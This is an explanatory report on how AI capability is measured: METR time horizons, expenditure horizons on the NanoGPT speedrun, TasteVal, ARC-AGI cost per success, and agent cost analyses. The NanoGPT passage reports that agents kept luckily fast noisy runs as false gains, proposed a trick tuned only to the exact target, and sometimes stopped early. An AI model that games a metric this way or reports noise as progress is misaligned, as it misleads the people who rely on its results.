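METR's testers were skilled but unfamiliar with the material, like a new employee or a freelancer in their first week. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of their own software projects and compared outside contractors with the maintainers, the staff who looked after the code. They reported times for both on four pieces of work:

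| Piece of work | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Part of issue 9 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. On issue 8, the contractor's work also needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The AI systems did roughly as well as expected from the contractors' times, but much worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files, which a maintainer could do in under five minutes, but no AI system completed it in about 30 attempts.

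Dividing every horizon by 5 or 18, which would turn 40 hours into between about two and eight hours of a maintainer's work, may not give an accurate figure for experienced staff. The contractors took about 64 to 93 minutes longer in all four cases, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. Perhaps most of that extra time was a fixed amount spent getting to know the project, which would matter much less in a 40-hour task. But longer work may also draw on more of the background knowledge that maintainers have, and four short cases can't show which effect is larger.

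The difference between workers who know the code and those who don't can also distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software. Its task lengths are estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who has already had a few hours to learn the code.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
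| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Some of the difference probably comes from how human times were determined for each dataset. For the easiest repairs, estimated to take less than 15 minutes, the researchers used a typical length of 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four of them. Weak models mostly solve easy tasks, so underestimating the length of those tasks lowers the weak models' horizons most and makes later progress look faster.

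### Other domains and messier work

Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR repeated its analysis in other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so at any moment AI might handle hours of work in one domain and only minutes or seconds in another.

Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as unclear scoring, irreversible mistakes and real-time coordination with others. They gave each of the longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

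For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered AI's success rate by about 8 percentage points. This may exaggerate the effect of messiness in general, since the researchers chose features that they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. The figure also can't simply be extended to a research paper, which is messier than anything they tested. But AI improved just as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

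Messiness doesn't always hurt AI more than people. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People's average time, which METR uses to measure a task's length, rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely.

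Measured performance also depends on how the work is scored. METR found that AI scores substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Automatic checks can pass work that follows the instructions but is useless for its real purpose.

Comparisons with AI companies' own work also suggest much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated models' 80% horizons by converting their scores on a general capability index to METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as the one Google reported. These estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. If the companies based their task lengths on staff who knew the code, that would also explain some of the gap.

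METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of a working week on tasks with automatic checks can therefore still fail at work that a researcher might finish in less time. To compare models with researchers at designing tests, METR's staff would also have to judge researchers' designs, without knowing which designs came from models.

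## AI research: how the result changes with time and money

Many tasks in AI research have no fixed end point. Someone who has made a program 10% faster can always try for 11%, so the result depends on how long they work and how much they spend on experiments. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR built RE-Bench from seven tasks of this kind, such as speeding up a training script or writing efficient code for a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. They compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who had eight hours for each attempt.

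According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when each side had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32, they scored twice as high as the agents. Someone could therefore cite the same study to show that AI was much better than experts at this work, about as good, or much worse.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

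The human score for 32 hours is the expected best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts, not the score of one expert who worked for 32 hours. Wijk and colleagues also divided the agents' time into shorter runs and counted the best one.

Extra time always helps with this method, but by less and less. Suppose a run is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. A single run averages 50, the best of four averages 80, and the best of 16 averages 94. Another 16 runs would add only 3 points.

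The method could make the human score too low, because one person with 32 hours could build on what they learned in the first eight, while four people each have to start from the beginning. It could also make the score too high, because taking the best of four people favours the most talented.

Counting only the best run is reasonable if a computer can score the results accurately, since a user would also keep the best one. But the user has to pay for every run, so the budget should include them all.

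### One pair of curves, several answers

A score curve shows how performance rises with the budget. METR's July 2026 note on metrics describes many ways to reduce a human curve and an AI curve to a single number. An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and a person's time costs $100 an hour. With a budget of *x* thousand dollars, the agent finds 40 × (1 − exp(−*x*)) of them and the person finds 100 × (1 − exp(−*x*/10)), where exp(−*x*) shrinks towards zero as *x* grows.

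| Budget | Agent finds | Person finds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |

These curves give at least four answers to the question of how the agent compares with the person:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score at equal budget | The agent finds 2.7 times as many improvements for $1,000, but 37% fewer for $10,000 |
| Human time for the agent's score | What the agent finds for $2,000 would take a person 42 hours |
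| Relative cost at a fixed score | Finding 20 improvements costs 3.2 times as much with the person, and finding 39 costs 1.3 times as much |
| Crossing point | The person finds more once the budget exceeds about $5,100 |

METR calls the crossing point the expenditure horizon, which differs from the point where an employer would do best to stop paying for the agent. After the first $1,800, each extra dollar buys more improvements if it is spent on the person, because the agent has already found most of what it can. By then, the agent has done work that would have cost about $4,050 in human time, a saving of roughly $2,250. An employer with $10,000 who switched at that point would end up with 71 improvements, compared with 63 from the person alone.

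Some of these measures stop working when AI is ahead at every budget. The curves then never cross, so there is no expenditure horizon. The time a person would need to match the agent's score is also undefined if no person could reach that score, however long they worked. Relative cost at a fixed score still works if the tester picks a score people can reach. The crossing point can also be unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, which is how Claude Opus 4.5 got a human-relative time horizon of 840,000 years.

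The curves are hard to measure. People plan differently for a week of work than for a day, so a person's progress after the first day of a week-long attempt may understate what they could do in a day. Agents may also stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents finished after spending less than half of their budget for AI use, and one stopped seven hours before its deadline even though its own automated reviewer had just rejected its paper. A tester who didn't notice this might conclude that more money wouldn't have helped.

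### The price of a 1% improvement

METR first measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR estimated the cost of human effort by first asking two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on these for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' figures, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates to match. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

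This estimate is very uncertain. One of the six records took 5 hours and gave a 1.3% speedup, while another took 16 hours and gave 0.3%. The estimate also leaves out much of the contributors' thinking. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year considering and discussing ideas, which he couldn't assign to particular records. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours per record.

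METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, covering both the models and their experiments, to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. Opus 4.8's final version was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%.

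The agents had appeared to do better until METR rechecked their results by running each apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no progress. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will often pick one that was just lucky. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions. If they were all equally fast and the measurements had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best one would typically look about 0.9% faster than average.

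Some of the real improvements were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would be acceptable, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves Opus 4.8 with a gain of about 0.9%, worth roughly $2,250 of human work, and GPT-5.5 with about 0.5%, worth roughly $1,250. One rejected idea, to stop training part of the model just before it reached the target, worked only for that exact target. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

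### How far to trust the horizons

The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at the lowest price but well behind at the other two prices.

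METR argues that the speedup at the crossing point depends less on the price of human labor than the horizon does. This holds for Opus 4.8 at the middle and highest prices, where the speedup is 1.3% and 1.4%. At the lowest price it is only 0.1%, because the human curve overtakes the agent's almost immediately. The argument therefore holds only if human labor is expensive enough for the agent to find most of its improvements before people catch up.

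The setup was also inefficient. The agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The contributors usually worked with a single GPU, and one spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records. METR expects that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizons, because the agents had nearly stopped improving before the curves crossed. This is plausible at the two higher prices, but at $1,000 the curves cross while the agents are still improving quickly, so cheaper experiments could matter more.

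The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR also tested only agents working alone, while researchers often use AI as an assistant. People with AI might do better than either alone, although METR cites evidence that AI assistance can make people's results worse. The horizons therefore don't measure how much AI speeds up researchers who use it.

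### Why a second run adds less

Running an agent twice doesn't give twice the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. Once the robot has picked the low apples, more time makes little difference.

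In the model, the share of apples left on the tree is

*λ* × exp(−*rh* − *qa*) + (1 − *λ*) × exp(−*rh*)

where *λ* is the share within the robot's reach, *h* and *a* are the amounts spent on people and robots, and *r* and *q* are how quickly each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can reach. The invented curves above follow this model, with *λ* = 0.4, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 1, and spending in thousands of dollars.

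In that example, the agent finds 35 improvements with its first $2,000 and only 5 more with its second. A person who finds 35 improvements in 42 hours would find another 23 in the next 42. So replacing one person with one agent might work well, but replacing two people with two agents would not.

The expenditure horizon also depends on who has already worked on the program. If people have already spent $10,000 on it, the number of improvements that the person and the agent each find falls by the same proportion, so the curves still cross at $5,100. If another agent has already spent $2,000, most of the easy improvements are gone, and a second agent would do worse than the person at every budget. Its expenditure horizon would be zero, although it is as capable as the first agent.

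The starting program for the NanoGPT result already contained work by AI. In an April 2026 review of the first 77 records, METR found four that the official history credited partly to AI agents. None was among the deeper ideas, but METR judged them similar to recent human contributions. An agent starting from record 78 therefore had fewer easy improvements left to find.

The model also predicts a burst of progress each time a new AI model lets the agents do more, followed by a slowdown. It leaves out some ways that people and agents could do better, such as one discovery making others possible. Cunningham and Shetty use it only for rough estimates. In one passage they value what agents could add in March 2026 at about a week of professional work, and in another at about a month.

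### Newer models with more time

Later runs on another track of the speedrun suggest that newer agents keep improving for longer. This track counts training steps instead of time, and contestants mainly change the optimizer, the method that adjusts the model during training. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 AI models. The runs started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

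| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over roughly the next week, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. The models' ranking also changed with time, as Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but finished behind it. Prime Intellect sells computing, so it has an interest in showing that long runs are worthwhile.

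The human record also changes over time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) announced that agents had beaten the human baseline on this track, taking 2,930 steps against 2,990. When the company ran the later tests, the human record was 390 steps lower. The May result had also taken about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Prime Intellect used idle machines, but at $2.50 an hour the computing would have cost $35,000.

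### AI ahead at every budget

By October 2026, AI had overtaken human experts on some research tasks at every budget tested. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight tasks, such as selecting training data. The experts and the models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer, based on Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for both. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of GPU time. The human baseline was therefore people working with AI, though they couldn't use it to design or interpret experiments.

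The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts by very different margins depending on the measure:

| Measure | Opus 5.5 compared with experts |
|---|---|
| Final score with 40 hours of GPU time | 1.14 times as high |
| GPU time needed for the same score | 2.3 times less |
| Average cost of an attempt | $282, against $9,123 |

Scores usually rise slowly near the end of an attempt, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier. The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Relative to the experts, the leading models' efficiency in using GPU time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

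The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's efficiency advantage over the experts is 1.15 to 4.37, which supports a lead but leaves its size uncertain. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also came out ahead of the experts, but their intervals include a tie. The comparison was demanding for the models because each model's average over its runs was compared with the best human attempt on each task, out of an average of three. Counting all the attempts, the best human result cost about $27,000 per task.

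Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted scores against total spending for four of the tasks. Opus 5.5 outscored the experts at every budget they observed, so it had no expenditure horizon. On RE-Bench two years earlier, people had overtaken the agents when both had more time. TasteVal's tasks are different, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI improved, but the RE-Bench pattern no longer holds for all research tasks.

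The models weren't better than the experts at everything. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, which could lead to the same false gains as in the NanoGPT study. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either.

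TasteVal's tasks also come with a quick and accurate score, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts knew how their work would be scored, so the lower figure is unfair to the model. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

Research papers are harder to score. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an agent based on Opus 4.8 worked on open problems from the same starting points as two human teams. After six days, it had completed a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, so two rejections are weak evidence that the agent was worse than a typical researcher.

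## Puzzles and software: what each success costs

Spending more on an open-ended research task buys a better result, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up with AI. If a puzzle has only one right answer, more money can only raise the chance of finding it, so a success rate is of little use without the cost of each attempt. An AI system may solve more puzzles than people do at a price nobody would pay, or solve fewer and still cost less per solution.

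### o3 and the price of a puzzle

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, yet GPT-4o scored 5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 unpublished puzzles at two budgets:

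| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. With the high budget, the AI solved about 12 more puzzles than with the low one, at an extra cost of $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle. Only the low-budget score qualified for the public leaderboard, which limited each run to $10,000.

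The cost of $4,560 is an estimate of what a customer would have paid. It has changed twice, but every version is hundreds of times what a person cost. Many early reports put it at around $3,000. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the low-budget run on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 and that the high budget used about 172 times as much computation, which implies about $2,900 per puzzle. ARC Prize later recalculated the costs using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro model and then that of o3-pro. One row of its table still lists $66,772 for the 400 public puzzles, ten times the original figure, probably left over from the first recalculation. At that rate, the high-budget run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle.

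Customers could never buy the tested system. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

Even the 87.5% was below what some people can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a separate private set of the original puzzles, and that between them they solved every puzzle.

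### How fast the price fell

By July 2026, a much cheaper model had passed o3's best score. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives the model a score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle. Compared with o3's high-budget run, the price had fallen by a factor of about 228,000 in 19 months, halving roughly every 33 days.

That factor depends heavily on the starting point, because o3's last 12 percentage points were extremely expensive. Compared with the low-budget run, which cost $26 per puzzle, the price fell by a factor of 1,300, halving about every eight weeks. This understates the fall, because DeepSeek's model also scored 13 points higher. By either comparison, AI went from costing more than a person to costing a small fraction as much.

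Prices for other work will not necessarily fall as fast, because developers had good reason to get better at this particular kind of problem. The puzzles' format had been public since 2019, and OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles.

### Cost per correct answer

The cost per correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, each correct answer costs $8, because it takes four attempts on average to get one.

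ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025, is a real case where the cheaper attempt costs more per success. ARC Prize gave each puzzle to two to ten members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The human score is therefore often given as 100%, but that is the group's combined result. The AI news site Data Phoenix reports that the average person solved 60%, at a cost of $17 per puzzle, including an attendance fee.

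| Solver | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | $17.00 | 60% | $28 |
| o3, low setting (April 2025) | $1.22 | 1.9% | $64 |
| o4-mini, low setting (April 2025) | $0.05 | 1.6% | $3.13 |
| Best competition entry (November 2025) | $0.20 | 24% | $0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 2026) | $0.04 | 61.4% | $0.07 |

An attempt by o3 cost a fourteenth as much as an attempt by a person, but a correct answer from o3 cost more than twice as much as one from a person. A correct answer from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini already cost about a ninth as much as one from a person, although the model failed on more than 98% of the puzzles.

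The average price of a success is a useful measure for a buyer who has many tasks and doesn't mind which of them get done. Someone who needs a particular puzzle solved can't rely on it, because o4-mini may fail that puzzle however many times it tries. The success rate on that puzzle matters more to them.

The table also leaves out checking. ARC Prize has an answer key, but a customer usually doesn't, and has to pay to find out which answers are right. If someone checks every answer, the cost per correct answer becomes

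(cost of attempt + cost of check) ÷ success rate

If checking each answer cost 50 cents, a correct answer would cost $34 from o4-mini and $29 from people, so o4-mini would lose its advantage. A correct answer from DeepSeek would cost $0.88, nearly all of it for checking. When attempts are this cheap, a better success rate saves money mainly because somebody has fewer wrong answers to check.

### Efficiency as part of the score

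ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The test rewards completing levels in few actions, meaning moves that affect the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

*s* = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

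where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number that the AI took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Levels that the agent doesn't complete score zero. The score for a game with *n* levels is a weighted average that gives more weight to later, harder levels:

(1 × *s*₁ + 2 × *s*₂ + … + *n* × *s*ₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

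An agent that completes only some of a game's levels can score at most those levels' share of the weight. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

Squaring discourages an agent from trying every possible move until something works. It can also produce a different ranking from a plain count of games solved. Suppose three agents play a game with five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions:

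| Agent | Efficiency score | Game solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all five levels in 20 actions each | 100% | Yes |
| Completes all five levels in 40 actions each | 25% | Yes |
| Completes the first four levels in 20 actions each | 67% | No |

The third agent easily beats the second on efficiency, but on a plain count the second has solved the game and the third hasn't.

### Who the people were

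ARC Prize tested about 500 people in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. They were members of the public rather than experts, and many were unemployed or underemployed. None had seen the games before.

The Decoder reports that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize now uses the median player among those who completed each level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. Different people may set the baseline on different levels.

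An average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. This is partly because many people didn't finish the games, and partly because the formula penalises slow play more than it rewards fast play. If one person completes a level in half the baseline number of actions and another takes twice the baseline, they score 1.15 and 0.25, an average of 0.70.

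By a simple count of games solved, people did slightly worse. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people solved the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games. This figure is lower than OpenAI's estimate because it gives no credit for completing only some of the levels.

When the test came out, ARC Prize announced that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure meant that at least two people had solved each game, whereas the AI figure was an efficiency score. Humans would have scored roughly 48% on the same efficiency scale. The gap was still very large, but it lasted only a few months.

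### The best results so far

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. This depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tests some models with an adapter that preserves their private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores with the standard harness:

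| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. OpenAI complained about the standard harness in July, after finding that two settings it uses in its own products raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The argument is reasonable, since people also remember what they were thinking a move ago, though the company benefits from higher scores. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

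A plain count would leave the top score at 100%, since reaching that requires completing every game, but it could change the other scores considerably. A model could score 70.3% by solving every game with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 70% of games and making no progress on the rest. A plain count would give 100% in the first case and 70% in the second.

The cap on each level's score also hides how far ahead the best models are. According to R&D World, the September version of GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed in one run with the adapter, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Without the cap, a level completed in half the human's actions would score 400%, and the total could have risen far above 100%, as the average did for Atari games.

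### Few actions, high cost

The ARC-AGI-3 score emphasizes efficiency but does not measure cost. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs separately and lists $18,817 for Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter. The unpublished test set has 55 games, according to an ARC Prize post relayed in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, so each game cost about $342.

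Each human attempt at a game cost about $12.78, before bonuses. If people solve 42% of the unpublished games, as they did of the public ones, each solved game costs about $30, or $35 with the bonus. Astra solved far more of the games and used fewer actions, but each of its successes cost roughly ten times as much as a person's. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, o4-mini cost less per success than people did but was much less likely to succeed.

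A higher reasoning setting can also reduce the total cost. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for $48,090 at the medium one. It needed fewer moves at the highest setting, and each move requires another call to the model.

### Are software agents getting more expensive?

ARC-AGI puzzles stay the same while models improve, so the price of a given score falls. METR's time horizon rises as models complete longer software tasks, so the question there is whether the cost of running the models rises faster than the cost of the human labour they could replace.

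In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that these costs might be rising exponentially. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in hours of human work. If a task at a two-hour horizon costs $20, the agent's hourly cost is $10.

METR had published a chart of the horizon that each agent reached at different levels of spending per task. The curves rise and then flatten, so each agent has a point, which Ord calls the sweet spot, where its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, extra money extends the horizon by less and less. Ord also marks a saturation point, where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot and a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

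The agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Near the longest tasks they could complete, Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour, and o3's rose from $40 to $350, nearly three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.

Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, an expensive older one. Ord warns against relying on the finding that some agents cost as much as people.

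A 2026 analysis on LessWrong used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and divided the cost of each run by what a person would cost for the same task. The median cost ratio for leading models was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

### A spending limit or an actual bill

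The two methods can give very different answers for the same agent. Suppose an agent always spends $1 for each hour a person would need. It solves half of the two-hour tasks and a few eight-hour ones, which help raise its fitted horizon to two hours. To let it finish the eight-hour tasks, a tester has to set a limit of at least $8 per task. Dividing an $8 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $4 an hour, four times the agent's actual hourly rate.

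According to the LessWrong analysis, this happened with GPT-5. Its successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the limit was above $10. Most of the gain above $10 came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. Across models, the analysis finds that the method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much, it could also create or hide a trend.

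Ord's figure is still useful for estimating how much a tester must be willing to spend per task to get an agent's full horizon. The last part of that horizon is expensive, as were o3's last 12 points on ARC-AGI. But the figure is a poor estimate of an employer's average bill, because most runs finish well below the limit.

The cost ratio has a different weakness, a selection effect. Suppose half of all two-hour tasks would cost an agent $5 and the other half $500, and it fails on all the expensive ones. Based on successful runs alone, two-hour tasks would appear to cost $5. A more capable model that also solved some of the $500 tasks would appear more expensive, even if each task cost the same as before. The 3% may therefore describe an unusually cheap subset of the work. The analysis acknowledges this but notes that ratios also stay well below 100% at the 80% horizon, where models solve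 most of the tasks.

Failed attempts also cost money. If a success costs *S*, a failure costs *F* and the success rate is *p*, the cost per success is

*S* + *F* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At a 50% success rate, each success costs *S* + *F*, the cost of one successful run plus one failed run. If both cost 3% of the human price, each success costs 6%. If failed runs continue until they cost 30%, each success costs 33%. When the analysis included failures, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but hardly changed for most other models.

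Another test in the same analysis avoids most of the selection problem. It measures the affordable horizon, which is the longest task on which a model has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying under a cost limit. Expensive successes count as failures instead of dropping out of the data. The affordable horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, whether the limit was 1/4 or 1/32 of the human cost. This is the best evidence against Ord's prediction that affordable work will fall further behind METR's trend, though it covers only METR's tasks, which a computer can score at almost no cost.

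Real software often needs a person to review it, as Claude's accounts did. At $120 an hour, a person doing a two-hour task costs $240. An agent at 3% of that price costs about $7 per attempt. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to review each attempt and half of them succeed, each success costs about $74, or 31% of the human price. Doubling the agent's spending would raise this to 37%, while halving the review time would cut it to 19%. For work like this, the time it takes to check an agent's work matters more than the disputed price of running the agent.

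## Mathematics: proving theorems and the rest of the subject

Checking an agent's work is often the most laborious part of using it, but a computer can easily check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This makes it easier to establish what AI has achieved in mathematics than in most fields. By November 2026, AI had proved statements that no one had managed to prove, despite attempts. But mathematicians also choose questions, judge one another's work and explain results, so a claim about "mathematics" covers more than proofs.

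A single score for mathematics can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-domain test, yet GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version, solved only 6 of 48 problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a research-level test from Epoch AI.

### Set problems

A set problem has an answer that its author already knows. FrontierMath consists of unpublished set problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The figures in the table, including the first and latest results, come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

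| Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

The last three scores come from a revised version of the tier, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

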